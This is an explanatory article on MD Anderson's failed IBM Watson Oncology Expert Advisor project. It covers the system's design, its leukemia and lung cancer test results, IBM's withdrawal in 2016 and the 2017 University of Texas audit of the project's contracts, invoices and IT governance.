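# IBM Watson at MD Anderson: the failure of the Oncology Expert Advisor project

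## What MD Anderson and IBM set out to build, 2011 to 2013

Between 2012 and 2016, the University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston paid outside firms about $62 million for the Oncology Expert Advisor (OEA), a computer system meant to advise doctors on cancer treatment. The hospital never adopted it for patient care.

Fierce Biotech took the figure from an audit that the University of Texas System, the hospital's parent body, published in January 2017. *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum* quotes the auditors' description of the OEA as "not in clinical use". The Daily Herald's *IBM Watson's next feat?*, a reprint of a 2015 Washington Post story, describes some leukemia doctors consulting it about a real patient, but they did so only as part of a trial.

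### Watson, the hospital and the software

The OEA ran on Watson, IBM's question-answering technology. Watson became famous in February 2011, when it beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the most successful players of the American quiz show Jeopardy!. It played without an internet connection, using about 200 million stored pages. Given a clue in ordinary English, the program searched those pages for candidate answers, scored each one against many kinds of evidence, such as whether the date fit and whether it was the right sort of thing, and combined the scores into a level of confidence. It answered only if its confidence cleared a set minimum, as Rob High, who was Watson's chief technology officer, and a donor to the project explained in Scientific American's *Expert Cancer Care May Soon Be Everywhere, Thanks to Watson*.

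IBM then looked for customers. The Jeopardy! machine had run on ninety servers, but by October 2013 the company had a commercial version that ran on one. It was also developing a separate cancer product, later sold as Watson for Oncology, with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Helping doctors choose treatments was harder than answering quiz clues, which have one correct answer that the show's writers know in advance. When a patient's leukemia comes back, good specialists may disagree about what to do next, and the facts they need may be scattered through years of notes.

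MD Anderson had many such notes. It was the largest cancer centre in the United States, according to Dana-Farber, the Boston cancer institute, and it cared for more than 100,000 patients a year in Houston alone. US News & World Report had ranked it first for cancer care in nine of the eleven years to 2012, according to MD Anderson (2012).

The OEA was a form of clinical decision support, which is software that gives a clinician information or suggestions about a particular patient. Simple versions warn that two drugs interact, but the OEA's designers wanted a ranked list of treatments for each patient, with the evidence behind each treatment. Such software needs the patient's data, which a hospital keeps in its electronic medical record, the computer system that holds test results, prescriptions and doctors' notes. MD Anderson used its own system, ClinicStation. Unlike test results, which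 are tidy numbers, notes are free text full of abbreviations, and they are often the only record of why a treatment stopped. Ordinary software could do little with them, so a program that had handled Jeopardy! clues looked very attractive.

### The problem the system was for

Most people with cancer are treated by community oncologists, who work in local hospitals and clinics, and never see a specialist at a place like MD Anderson. Mark Kris, a lung cancer specialist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, put the share of patients treated outside specialised centres at 85% and noted that new findings can take years to reach every practice. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* reports that more than 216,000 cancer citations were added to the PubMed index in 2019. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world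 evidence* lists the sources a busy oncologist may have to consult about a single patient: journals, national guidelines, trial registries and insurers' treatment rules.

Lynda Chin, who led the OEA project, said in Texas Medical Center's *IBM Watson Joins MD Anderson in Cancer Fight* (2014) that patients from the community usually reach a centre like hers only after several treatments have failed, when the chance of a cure is very low. She argued that it would be better to improve the first treatment, close to home. She called the OEA a "knowledge equalizer" and spoke of "democratization" because it was meant to let a doctor anywhere draw on what the Houston specialists knew.

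The project faced two problems that call for different systems. The first is that nobody can read all the literature, though a program can search it because it is written down. The second is that expert judgement is concentrated in a few hospitals, and much of it is unwritten. MD Anderson and IBM acknowledged this when they described valuable data as "trapped in the minds and notes of clinicians and researchers". To pass that judgement on, the project would first have to get it from the specialists and then show that the software's advice matched theirs.

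The project also aimed to support research. In December 2012 IBM published a short case study, *Major Cancer Research Center* (2012), about an unnamed client whose project matches MD Anderson's. It describes a "Watson Oncology Research Advisor" intended mainly for researchers, who wanted to match patients to clinical trials, track side effects and find out which treatments worked for patients with which attributes. IBM said the product was needed because trials were slow, with only 6% finishing on time, while $95 billion a year was spent on medical research. The case study barely mentions community oncologists. Within two years Chin and IBM were presenting the OEA as a research tool, an assistant for MD Anderson's own doctors and a second opinion for doctors elsewhere. These three groups of users overlap, but a leukemia professor in Houston and a general oncologist in a small town need different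 help, so a tool that suits one may be of little use to the other.

### The people and the June 2012 contract

Chin was a physician and scientist known for work on cancer genomics and mouse models of cancer. She was the first head of MD Anderson's Genomic Medicine department and directed the science at its Institute for Applied Cancer Science, which develops drugs. She had come from Dana-Farber with her husband, Ronald DePinho. The University of Texas System's Board of Regents named him sole finalist for the presidency of MD Anderson in May 2011, and he became its fourth president that year, so the head of the hospital was married to the head of the project. Chin left in April 2015 for a post at the University of Texas System, MD Anderson's parent body, which announced the move in *Lynda Chin, M.D., to lead UT System’s new health care transformation initiative* (2015). She later told Xconomy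 that she had not been involved with the OEA since leaving (*UT’s Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*).

Courtney DiNardo, an assistant professor in the leukemia department, was the doctor the public saw using the system. Manoj Saxena, general manager of IBM's Watson business, was the company's spokesman in 2013. Much of the money was to come from Jho Low, an investor whose Jynwel Charitable Foundation promised $50 million. Low told the Washington Post that his interest began when MD Anderson specialists advised remotely on his grandfather's leukemia treatment in Malaysia. The OEA was meant to provide much the same service by computer.

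MD Anderson signed its contract with IBM in June 2012, according to the trade magazine CIO. The project's first target was myelodysplastic syndromes (MDS), a group of blood cancers in which the bone marrow makes too few healthy blood cells and which can turn into acute leukemia. The plan in IBM's case study was to cover "other forms of leukemia" next and then "cancers in general". The project later moved on to other leukemias and to lung cancer.

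The commentator Dinsmore, in *More Trainwreck Thoughts*, argues that MDS was a poor place to start. By his figures, the United States has about 15,000 new cases a year, roughly 10,000 of them in the lower-risk group that the project first addressed, and MD Anderson treated only about 300. He finds it odd to build a model around a disease the hospital rarely sees. He has a point, because a system that learns from past cases needs a lot of them. But starting with a narrow target is normal caution in medical software, and the leukemia department, the largest leukemia practice in the country according to MD Anderson (2013), had the specialists to check the output. The goal of extending the system from that first target to "cancers in general" is harder to justify, since each new cancer brings its own drugs, guidelines and vocabulary.

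### Moon Shots and APOLLO

In September 2012, three months after the contract, DePinho launched the Moon Shots Program, named after President Kennedy's 1962 speech at nearby Rice University. The program aimed to cut deaths from eight cancers, including MDS and acute myeloid leukemia, and might cost as much as $3 billion over ten years. DePinho had first put the idea to his staff a year earlier, when he asked what they could do if they were to think boldly and "ignore the usual strictures on resources that encumber academic research".

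Six teams would work on the eight cancers, and shared "platforms" would supply them with technology. Several of the platforms dealt with data. By October 2013 the hospital was building one called APOLLO (Adaptive Patient-Oriented Longitudinal Learning and Optimization), also led by Chin. MD Anderson's *APOLLO Platform* describes a plan to collect patients' histories, results from their tissue samples and research data in a standard form and store them in one central warehouse. The hospital planned to include a million past and current patients.

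The OEA was supposed to work on top of APOLLO, which would gather the data. Watson would read the notes, help build a profile of each patient and compare it with the published literature and guidelines. The OEA would then offer the doctor treatment options, including trials of experimental drugs for which the patient might qualify. Its success therefore depended partly on APOLLO, which in October 2013 was itself only a limited pilot in the leukemia department.

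### The announcement of October 2013

On Friday 18 October 2013 the partners presented the OEA to the public at a news conference on the first year of the Moon Shots. In a press release headlined "MD Anderson Taps IBM Watson to Power 'Moon Shots' Mission", MD Anderson (2013) announced that it "is using" Watson "for its mission to eradicate cancer". In the next sentence it said that the two organisations would showcase a "prototype". The rest is largely about the future, and "expected to" occurs five times, for the help to clinicians, the help to researchers, the access by mobile device, Watson's part in APOLLO and the comparison of patients. A careful reader could work out from the text that the system was not finished, but not from the headline alone.

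DiNardo gave reporters a plainer account the same day. In Forbes' *IBM's Watson Now Tackles Clinical Trials At MD Anderson Cancer Center*, she described the system as "still in testing and not quite ready for the mainstream yet". Only ten of the hospital's oncologists had taken part, over a little less than a year. They had worked with real patients' data, but nobody had yet applied the system's advice to a real patient, a step that might come in early 2014. Bio-IT World's *Alemtuzumab, My Dear Watson* (2013) also reported that doctors were still testing the system's knowledge before the hospital would let it advise on treatment.

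In a demonstration at the news conference, the audience watched the computer produce treatment recommendations for individual patients. The team had put 25,000 leukemia cases into it, according to The Texas Tribune. DiNardo, who presented, stressed that "the ultimate decision rests in the hands of the clinicians". Saxena told the audience that Watson "learns and grows like humans do". According to Forbes, a doctor could click on any option to see the papers or patient data behind it and the confidence level Watson assigned to that source. The system could also raise alerts, for instance that a patient with a dangerously low count of one type of white blood cell should start preventive antibiotics.

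All this would be useful if it worked reliably, but a demonstration cannot establish that, because the presenters could choose the cases. The number 25,000 measures how much data went in, and neither the press release nor the Tribune's report gives any figure for how often the recommendations were right. The one performance figure in the release, a 240 percent improvement since Jeopardy!, is for Watson in general and not for its work on cancer.

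DiNardo's own example could easily mislead a reader about how far the work had progressed. In a blog post published that day, which Forbes quoted, she recalled standing in for a colleague and having to make a decision about one of his complicated cases. Preparing might normally have taken her all afternoon. With Watson, she wrote, she could get the patient's history and treatment recommendations "in seconds". This reads like an account of ordinary clinical work, but Forbes reported that no patient's treatment had followed the system's advice. DiNardo could vouch from experience for a smaller, quite believable benefit, which was having all of a patient's data on one screen when organising it used to take hours.

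MD Anderson told patients about the OEA on 12 November, in *The future of cancer treatment and research* (2013). According to the introduction, doctors and researchers "will soon" use the system, starting with leukemia, and the hospital hopes to have it in all its clinics eventually. Asked about timing, DiNardo says that the OEA is in "the testing and evaluation stage" and that nobody yet knows when it will be available to leukemia patients or other patients. The article also says that any physician with an internet connection would be able to access MD Anderson's expertise, and that those who were not leukemia experts could use the OEA as "an expert second opinion".

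The OEA continued to be described both as a tool in use and as one still in training. In August 2014 the Texas Medical Center, the Houston medical district that includes MD Anderson, published an article on the project with photographs of DiNardo. The caption describes her using Watson "while consulting with patients and colleagues", but the article says the OEA "is being trained".

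## How the system worked, how it tested and how work stopped, 2013 to 2016

Doctors at MD Anderson began testing the leukemia version of the OEA on 1 October 2013, a little over two weeks before the news conference. In an agenda paper for its Board of Regents, the University of Texas System (2014) described the early results as "positive" but gave no figures. The project team published some figures in a conference abstract later that year, and more in a journal paper after the work had stopped.

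### One patient's route through the system

The designers wanted the OEA to imitate a consultation in which a doctor describes a case to a specialist colleague and asks what to do. An invented example is a 68-year-old woman with lower-risk MDS. Her local doctor gave her transfusions and then epoetin, a drug that prompts the bone marrow to make red blood cells. The epoetin helped for a year and then stopped working, so she has come to Houston.

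The OEA starts with the patient's record. Blood counts are easy to read, but a doctor's note might say "epo since spring, resp lost, d/c", and the program has to identify the drug, determine which spring the doctor meant and establish whether "d/c" stands for "discontinued" or "discharged". The developers used machine learning for this, so the program picked up patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The examples were past cases for which the team had established the right answers, known as the ground truth.

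The OEA builds a case summary from these facts in date order, covering the diagnosis, the chromosome tests, the transfusions, and each drug's start, end and effect. The summary changes as new results arrive.

The program then suggests treatments by weighing the woman's profile against national guidelines, the medical literature and MD Anderson's expertise. Its source for the literature was Medline, the main index of medical journals, with more than 23 million abstracts. The program might suggest lenalidomide if her tests show that part of chromosome 5 is missing, or azacitidine if they do not, and it links each suggestion to the supporting evidence. It should not suggest epoetin again, but it can rule the drug out only if the summary correctly records what she has already taken and why she stopped.

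The OEA then looks for clinical trials she could join by checking her profile against each trial's entry rules, such as an age range, a minimum blood count or no previous use of a certain drug. The 2014 version covered trials at MD Anderson. The later paper describes a search of ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public register.

The last step is care advice, in which the OEA warns of side effects and suggests supportive treatment. For instance, it might advise her doctor to test for iron overload, which repeated transfusions can cause.

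The 2014 abstract also lists a function for researchers, who could use the OEA to find groups of similar patients and generate hypotheses. IBM had put this purpose first in its 2012 case study. It is not among the later paper's three core functions, which are all for doctors treating patients.

Each step depends on the one before it. If the program misreads a date in the woman's notes, the mistake goes into the summary and can then distort the suggested treatments and the choice of trials. A test of the whole system would therefore start with raw records and check the final output.

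### The leukemia test of 2014

*MD Anderson's Oncology Expert Advisor Powered by IBM Watson*, a 2014 conference abstract in the Journal of Clinical Oncology, reported how accurately the OEA suggested standard-of-care treatment, meaning the accepted treatment outside a trial. The team trained the OEA on 400 historical cases, far fewer than the 25,000 it had mentioned at the news conference, and tested it on 200 leukemia cases. Overall accuracy was 82.6%, with a false positive rate of 2.9% and a false negative rate of 0.4%.

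A suggestion counted as "correct" if it matched what MD Anderson's physicians had decided, whether or not the treatment had worked.

The two error rates are also easy to misread, because the team defined them in its own way. A false positive normally means that a test found something that is not there, such as a disease in a healthy person. Here it meant a wrong answer that the OEA gave with high confidence, and a false negative meant a correct answer that it gave with low confidence. Neither rate includes wrong answers given with low confidence.

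That probably explains why the OEA's two error rates add up to only 3.3%, although an accuracy of 82.6% implies that it was wrong 17.4% of the time. The difference is at least 14.1%. Most of it may be wrong answers that the program gave with low confidence, but the abstract has no figure for them. The percentages also can't be simple shares of 200 cases, because 0.4% of 200 is less than one case. The team may have counted individual suggestions, and a case could have several.

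These definitions make some sense. A wrong recommendation given with high confidence is more dangerous than one given with low confidence, because a doctor is more likely to follow it. But the 2.9% depends on where the team drew the line between high and low confidence, and a reader who mistakes it for the OEA's overall error rate will think the system far better than it was.

The 82.6% score is also hard to judge. Leukemia specialists do not always agree, and if two of them would choose the same treatment in only 85% of these cases, the OEA was doing nearly as well as a colleague. But if most of the patients had received the same common treatment, a program that always named it would have scored well too. The abstract gives neither the rate of agreement between specialists nor the share of patients who received the most common treatment. It concluded that the OEA could suggest treatments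 with "reasonably high accuracy" and that the hospital expected to pilot it in clinical practice.

### The paper of 2018 and 2019

The fuller account is Simon and colleagues' *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Address the Knowledge Gaps in Cancer Care*, published online in November 2018 and in print in The Oncologist in June 2019. All its data came from past patients, and the team had established the ground truth for about 1,000 of them.

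The paper uses three standard measures. Precision is the share of a program's answers that are right. Recall is the share of all the right answers that the program finds. The F1 score combines them in a kind of average, the harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the invented patient's true history contains ten dated treatment events, such as the start of epoetin. The OEA lists twelve, and seven of them are right. Its precision is 7 out of 12, or 58%, and its recall is 7 out of 10, or 70%. The F1 score is 64%.

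Simon and colleagues report similar F1 scores, 63% to 65%, for facts that depend on time, such as the history of a patient's therapy. At 64%, the summary in the example leaves out three real events and contains five wrong entries. The program did much better on facts that do not depend on time, such as the diagnosis, with F1 scores of 90% to 96%.

Doctors nevertheless liked the case summary best. *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum* quotes two of them from the Washington Post's 2015 story. Koichi Takahashi, an assistant professor in the leukemia department, called Watson's ability to put together a patient's history "amazing" and said "He beats me". Candida Vitale, another physician, said that nobody could assemble so much information like that even by working all night. They may well have been right about how much the program could gather, but its accuracy was harder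 to judge on sight. A doctor could not tell that a treatment was missing from the summary without going back to the notes, which was the work the summary was meant to save.

The scores were higher for treatments and trials. The OEA found 99.9% of the approved therapies it should have suggested (its recall), but about one in eight of its suggestions was wrong (a precision of 88%). For clinical trials, recall was 97.9% and precision 96.9%. Favoring recall over precision is sensible when a specialist will check the list, because a specialist can quickly cross out a bad option but may not think of a good one that is missing. It suits a general oncologist less well, because the OEA was supposed to supply the knowledge needed to spot a bad option.

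These results are hard to reconcile with the poor timelines. The right treatment for a cancer that has come back depends on what the patient has already had, so a program that made so many timeline mistakes ought to miss more than one suitable therapy in a thousand. According to the paper's abstract, the suggestions were "based on constructed patient profiles", which seems to mean profiles that the OEA built itself. If so, the timelines cannot have mattered much in the test, perhaps because many of the patients were due for their first treatment. But the phrase could also mean profiles that clinicians had already corrected. In that case the 99.9% covers only the step from profile to suggestion, and a doctor who started from raw records would have got worse results.

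### Agreement with doctors and benefit to patients

None of these figures measures whether the OEA would have helped a patient, because the tests used cases of patients who had already been treated.

The 2014 benchmark also limited what the test could show. A program that always agreed with MD Anderson's leukemia specialists would have been of little use to them, at least for choosing standard treatments. Its value would have been to doctors elsewhere who might have chosen differently. To measure that, the project would have had to give the OEA to some community oncologists and not to others, then compare their treatment choices and their patients' side effects and survival. Neither publication reports such a trial. The OEA would also have had to process other hospitals' records, which have different abbreviations and gaps.

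Simon and colleagues claim only that their results demonstrated "technical feasibility", and say that the benefits they hope for will require better AI and the active leadership of clinical experts. That is a fair reading of their figures, but feasibility is a modest result for a project that set out to spread MD Anderson's expertise to doctors everywhere.

### From one blood disease to lung cancer

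The project's scope kept growing while the team was testing the OEA. The Medical Republic's *When it comes to medical care, the dreams of artificial intelligence* quotes the audit's description of the June 2012 contract, which limited version 1.0 to patients with lower-risk MDS. The contract described a "pilot solution" that would analyse MD Anderson's data for insights into patient outcomes. For commercial purposes, the two partners were also to learn how such data might feed into a separate Watson oncology product that IBM was developing with WellPoint, a health insurer.

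The project then expanded to five more types of leukemia, almost certainly in February 2013. CIO says this happened after eight months, which would be that February, while Dinsmore says the request went to the regents eighteen months after the start, which would be about December. According to the University of Texas System, the regents approved the contract for the leukemia system on 13 February 2013, and by December doctors had been testing that system for two months.

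According to CIO, the project took up lung cancer two years later, which means early 2015, around the time Chin left MD Anderson. News reports disagree about whether lung cancer was added to leukemia or replaced it. BioWorld's *Watson Health uses ASCO as springboard in oncology sector* says the project changed course to lung cancer "instead of" leukemia, and Engadget's *watson cancer research runs into trouble* (2017) describes a switch of emphasis. CIO says the project expanded to include lung cancer. These accounts could all be right if the contract covered both diseases but most of the new work was on lung cancer. Either way, the 2014 leukemia results could not show how well the lung version worked, and that version needed its own training cases and its own test. IBM and MD Anderson extended their contract twelve times in all.

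### The missing pilots at other hospitals

The plan for reaching community doctors dates from February 2014, when the regents considered spending up to $15 million of donated money on an outside firm to prepare for this. Under the three-phase plan in the University of Texas System's agenda paper, MD Anderson would start with a few partners from its network of hospitals, such as Banner Health in Phoenix, then add more partners and more cancers, and finally offer the system to the whole network. MD Anderson would also collect data on how the partners' patients responded to treatment.

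According to the regents' agenda paper, the first project had already "proven the feasibility of the tool". That was a strong claim four months into testing, before the team had published any results. But the paper also raised the question of whether doctors outside a specialist centre would be willing to use the OEA in their everyday work, which no laboratory test could answer.

As of September 2016, nobody had piloted the Oncology Expert Advisor (OEA) outside MD Anderson, even though, according to The Medical Republic, the contract called for a pilot. PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), the consultancy that MD Anderson hired to do business planning and connect the OEA to its databases, was responsible for part of this work.

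Chin gave the auditors two reasons, which Dinsmore quotes: "a lack of engagement or interest" among possible partners, and the time needed for compliance and security reviews of the cloud-based store that would hold the data. Dinsmore finds these hard to reconcile because a hospital with no interest would never get as far as a security review, but the two reasons could apply to different hospitals. His objection about the time is stronger. The regents approved the outside phase in February 2014, and IBM withdrew its support about thirty months later. Reviews of patient data are slow, but that is long enough to complete one for a small pilot.

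### The switch to Epic and the lung cancer pilot

The team ran pilots inside MD Anderson, first for leukemia and then for lung cancer. Both used ClinicStation, the hospital's own medical record system. In 2016 MD Anderson replaced ClinicStation with Epic, a commercial system, and nobody adapted the OEA to it.

The OEA needed a working connection to the medical record and information on where each kind of note and test result was stored and in what form. Without these, it could not read new patients' data, which every later step depended on. The invented patient's blood counts, for example, would be in Epic, where the OEA could not get them.

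In a passage quoted by Ars Technica, the auditors report that the hospital's cancer doctors and their staff told them testing could not resume until the team connected the OEA to Epic, the new record system, and updated its information on drugs and clinical trials. Trials open and close all the time, so without regular updates, a list soon directs doctors to studies that have stopped taking patients.

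The project's best-known figure comes from the same passage: staff told the auditors that the OEA had reached an accuracy "near 90 percent" in the internal lung cancer pilot. *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold*, in Becker's Hospital Review, explains this as agreement with experts, so the figure has the same limits as the leukemia score.

IBM later overstated the support for this figure. In a statement reproduced in *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum*, the company wrote that Watson had "achieved 90% accuracy in lung cancer decision support", and attributed this to "the state's finding". The auditors had only repeated what staff told them, and their review expressly gave no opinion on how well the system worked. Neither the auditors' passage nor IBM's statement gives the number of cases or the rule for counting an answer as accurate. The abstract of the 2019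 paper has no separate figure for lung cancer.

### The end of IBM's support

IBM stopped supporting the pilot system and a separate demonstration system on 1 September 2016. By then its agreement with MD Anderson stated that the OEA was "not ready for human investigational or clinical use", which ruled out research on people, including a formal trial, as well as ordinary care. The agreement prohibited any use of the system in treating patients, except as needed to test and evaluate it.

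IBM and MD Anderson described the project's end differently. According to Becker's Hospital Review, an IBM spokesperson told the Wall Street Journal that the pilot had succeeded and that MD Anderson could probably have continued it if it had wanted to. Ars Technica wrote that IBM had withdrawn after several stalls. MD Anderson told Ars Technica that it had put the project on hold "when it was appropriate to do so". IBM's version is hard to reconcile with the agreement, since a system that was unfit even for research on patients still needed a good deal of work. But IBM was right that the hospital had a choice, because it could have paid to connect the OEA to Epic and did not.

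The hold began in late 2016, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership*. MD Anderson then invited competitive bids, telling Ars Technica that it wanted "to see where the industry has progressed". IBM could bid because the invitation did not exclude companies that had already worked on the project.

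## What the University of Texas audit found, 2016 to 2017

University of Texas System auditors reviewed the OEA project in autumn 2016 and published their 48-page report on 31 January 2017, five months after IBM ended its support. According to a news story read out on the podcast This Week Health, they began the review because of concerns about how MD Anderson had paid millions of dollars to IBM and other suppliers.

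### What the auditors examined

The review covered contracts, purchasing and compliance with the rules, but not project management or software development. CIO quotes the auditors' warning not to read the report as an opinion on the system's "scientific basis or functional capabilities", which an outside consultant was reviewing separately.

IBM replied that the auditors had assessed purchasing, not the value of the system. *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum* calls that a fair reading. It is, but because the audit did not examine the software, it is not evidence for or against the software's value.

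Overall, the UT System Audit Office's *Annual Audit Report* (2017) concluded that MD Anderson's standard purchasing procedures were sufficient but that the hospital had not applied them consistently to this project.

### Where the $62.1 million went

Nearly all the money went to IBM and PwC. Ars Technica reports about $39 million for IBM and nearly $23 million for PwC, while CIO reports almost $40 million and over $21 million. The IBM figures are probably the same sum rounded differently, but the PwC figures are too far apart for that. Ars Technica's figures add up to about $62 million and CIO's fall roughly $1 million short, so PwC's total was probably close to $23 million.

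CIO may have left out part of PwC's work. PwC's database work became part of a wider hospital programme, first called the Big Data Initiative, so some of the cost could reasonably be counted under either that programme or the Oncology Expert Advisor project.

The two companies' fees make up nearly all of the $62.1 million, so the figure can include little or none of the time MD Anderson's own staff spent on the project. Specialists spent considerable time preparing the training cases and testing the system, so the full cost was higher. Engadget pointed out that technology companies often pay for projects like this themselves, but here the hospital paid.

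MD Anderson's financial commitment to IBM grew in stages. According to The Medical Republic, the first stage began with a payment of $2.4 million. After twelve contract extensions, IBM's total reached $39 million, about sixteen times that amount. The cost of PwC's business planning grew similarly, from less than $3 million to more than $20 million. Paying in stages can be sensible with an untested technology because the buyer can stop if a stage goes badly, but a buyer who keeps extending the same contract never finds out what a competitor would charge.

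IBM stood to earn more if the system went into operation. Dinsmore quotes a clause that would have required MD Anderson to pay IBM about one-third of the value it got from using Watson, with a minimum of $450,000 a month, or $5.4 million a year. The clause would have applied once the pilot was fully operational and the two sides had signed a production agreement. The system never reached that stage, so MD Anderson never owed the fee.

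Dinsmore takes the clause as proof that the OEA was a commercial venture and that MD Anderson only marketed it as a humanitarian one. A usage fee doesn't prove that by itself, since hospitals routinely pay for software. PwC's assignment is better evidence, because it was to produce a business plan for any Watson-based cancer products that MD Anderson might create. According to Xconomy, DePinho also told staff in February 2017 that the pause would allow the hospital to develop "a more mature commercialization plan". MD Anderson clearly hoped to earn money from the OEA, though it may also have wanted to help community oncologists.

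### Buying without competition

MD Anderson is a public institution, so Texas law and University of Texas System policy govern its purchases. It can buy from a single supplier without inviting other bids, but only with a formal justification and approval.

MD Anderson opened only one of the project's seven service agreements to competition. The other six were worth $51.4 million. For two of those six, the auditors found that nobody had formally justified and approved the decision to skip competition.

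According to The Medical Republic, staff told the auditors they recalled an "understanding" that IBM would get the work because Watson was its own technology and MD Anderson would have exclusive use of it. The first reason is sound, since nobody else could sell Watson. The second was wrong, because IBM had begun working with WellPoint in September 2011, and the June 2012 contract included a passage on that work. Neither reason would justify hiring PwC without competition to write a business plan, which plenty of firms can do.

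Sri Annaswamy, a Sydney consultant interviewed for the same article, argues that a buyer needs a "compelling reason" to choose IBM or PwC when about 90% of machine-learning algorithms are freely available. This was better advice in 2017 than it would have been in 2012, because TensorFlow, the first free tool he lists, came out in 2015.

The one competitive agreement was probably PwC's contract to take the OEA to other hospitals. The UT System Board of Regents' *Health Affairs Committee* (2014) describes a competitive search for a firm to do that job for no more than $15 million, and subtracting $51.4 million from the total leaves about $10.7 million. The comparison is approximate because the $51.4 million may be the contracts' stated value rather than the amount MD Anderson paid.

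### The regents' approval and the change order

Contracts above a set value needed Board of Regents approval. According to Ars Technica, the auditors found that some of the project's fees were just below that level.

Fees just under the limit broke no rule, but they kept the regents from reviewing those contracts. The auditors wrote that some actions on the project violated no specific policy but "could be perceived as inappropriate or lacking in transparency", and the fees seem to be among them. The explanation may be innocent, since managers in any large organisation tend to plan a first stage that they can approve themselves.

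The limit may have differed across the System. The UT System Board of Regents' *Consent Agenda* (2013) mentions a $1,000,000 threshold for two contracts of the System's central administration, while a chart from UT System (2026) refers to a threshold for MD Anderson as of October 2016.

CIO's claim that almost all of the money was spent without board approval is hard to reconcile with the regents' own papers. In February 2013 the regents approved a change to the IBM contract, apparently the one that Dinsmore values at $14 million. A year later, by his account, they approved the outside phase, for which the request was up to $15 million. The two approvals together come to as much as $29 million, nearly half the total.

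The regents' papers also show that DePinho recommended the second request, although his wife ran the project. Three of the System's executive vice chancellors recommended it too, and the chancellor at the time concurred. The System's leaders had thus endorsed some of the spending that its auditors later examined.

The auditors also found that an unauthorised person, Chin, had signed a change order, a document that alters an existing contract. She told Xconomy that it was "genuinely a mistake" and was quickly noticed and put right. This is the only finding she is reported to have accepted outright. Xconomy, summarising the audit, describes her as signing "contracts" without authority, whereas CIO mentions a single change order.

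### Research project or IT project

MD Anderson required its information technology department to approve and oversee new systems, a process known as IT governance. Chin did not take the OEA through it.

She defended this decision to Xconomy by saying that she had thought of the OEA as "an innovation research project" and "an experiment" from the beginning. She argued to the auditors that the project was too risky and ambitious for routine funding, and that the hospital's IT process was unsuitable for managing it because donors were paying for it directly.

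She also said that the IT department knew all about the project. MD Anderson's chief information officer, his deputy and the chief technology officer "all were involved in our weekly meetings", she told Xconomy, and should have raised any objections they had. In her written response to the auditors, she argued that the IT leaders had silently agreed that she need not follow their policies, because they had never specifically asked her to.

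The auditors did not accept this. They acknowledged that MD Anderson's rules were ambiguous about when the IT department had to be involved, but concluded that the department should have overseen the OEA because the project depended on IT professionals. According to Ars Technica, Chin accused them of trying to undermine her authority. She wrote that they had dismissed the expert opinion of the person who "conceptualized, designed and led the project", and that this "calls into question the objectivity of your findings".

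The Cancer Letter's *Is it research or run-of-the-mill IT?* (2017) asks how to classify the development of an AI system. The OEA was surely both research and IT. Testing a program on past patients' records for agreement with specialists is research. But the OEA also had to read current patients' records from the hospital's computers, which raises questions of security and compatibility whatever the project's purpose and whoever pays for it. Chin's argument about donors is therefore weak. The hospital's commercial plans don't support her argument either, since people rarely commission a business plan for an experiment.

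Her point about the weekly meetings is much better. If three of the most senior people in IT attended regularly and never asked for a formal review, they share responsibility for the lack of one. But attending the meetings was not the same as approving the project, and a formal review would have left a written record of what the IT department had checked and accepted.

The Medical Republic reports that the auditors thought IT governance would have prevented the failure of management and possibly the failure of the whole project. They had excluded system development from their review, so their claim about the whole project goes beyond what they examined. A formal process might have made someone responsible for connecting the OEA to Epic, but the hospital could have assigned that responsibility without a ruling on whether the project was research.

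### Invoices and missing records

Before paying an invoice, staff were supposed to check that the supplier had done the work and to record their approval. The auditors wrote that MD Anderson paid some invoices in full "regardless of whether contracted services were delivered as agreed upon". It left others unpaid for long periods even though the supplier had finished the work.

They looked closely at ten invoices, and The Medical Republic lists the results:

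| Evidence of review before payment | Invoices |
|---|---|
| Proper review and approval | 2 |
| Emails about the invoice, but no sign that staff followed the approval procedure | 3 |
| Staff remembered a spoken approval, but had no document | 4 |
| No conclusive evidence | 1 |

Eight of the ten invoices sampled lacked proper evidence, too many to explain by a few lost papers, though the sample is too small to give a reliable percentage for the whole project. The auditors also described obtaining all the contracts and their amendments as "challenging".

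Chin called the finding on invoices "inaccurate". "The deliverables were met; the deliverables were reviewed and the invoices paid," she told Xconomy. She conceded that the suppliers had not delivered exactly what the contracts had specified eighteen months earlier, and said this was "simply the nature of innovation projects".

William McRaven, the chancellor of the University of Texas System, which by then employed Chin, acknowledged the finding in his response to the audit, quoted by CIO. But he wrote that goals had inevitably shifted in research and development work, so the original contracts were often "moot in terms of specified deliverables". He also wrote that the incomplete records make it "impossible to determine whether or not the revised milestones were met", and said that MD Anderson must keep better records to support payments on projects that change over time.

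Chin and the auditors may be describing the same events. The auditors compared the work with the written contracts, while she compared it with the team's revised targets. Teams usually write such revisions into the contract, and this project could have done so at any of its twelve extensions. Without that record, nobody can establish whether Chin is right about most of the work.

The pilot at other hospitals is an exception, because changing the terms of a deliverable doesn't explain why the pilot never happened. But Chin left MD Anderson well before the project ended, so she may have meant only the work she had reviewed herself.

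### The deficit and Jho Low's pledge

The project was supposed to run largely on gifts. The regents' 2014 paper specifies "restricted gift funds" for the outside phase, meaning donations that the hospital could spend only on that purpose. The auditors found that MD Anderson had spent donations before receiving them. According to Ars Technica, this left the project with a deficit of $11.59 million. The Medical Republic writes that the research fund was overdrawn by nearly $10 million, a figure that may come from a different date or account.

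The $50 million that Jho Low's foundation pledged would have covered about 80% of the bills from IBM and PwC. But neither Ars Technica nor The Medical Republic names the donors whose money had not arrived or links the deficit to Low. Dinsmore suggests only that such a large pledge may have given the team "false assurance" that it didn't need to worry about budget approvals. None of the three sources says how much the foundation actually paid.

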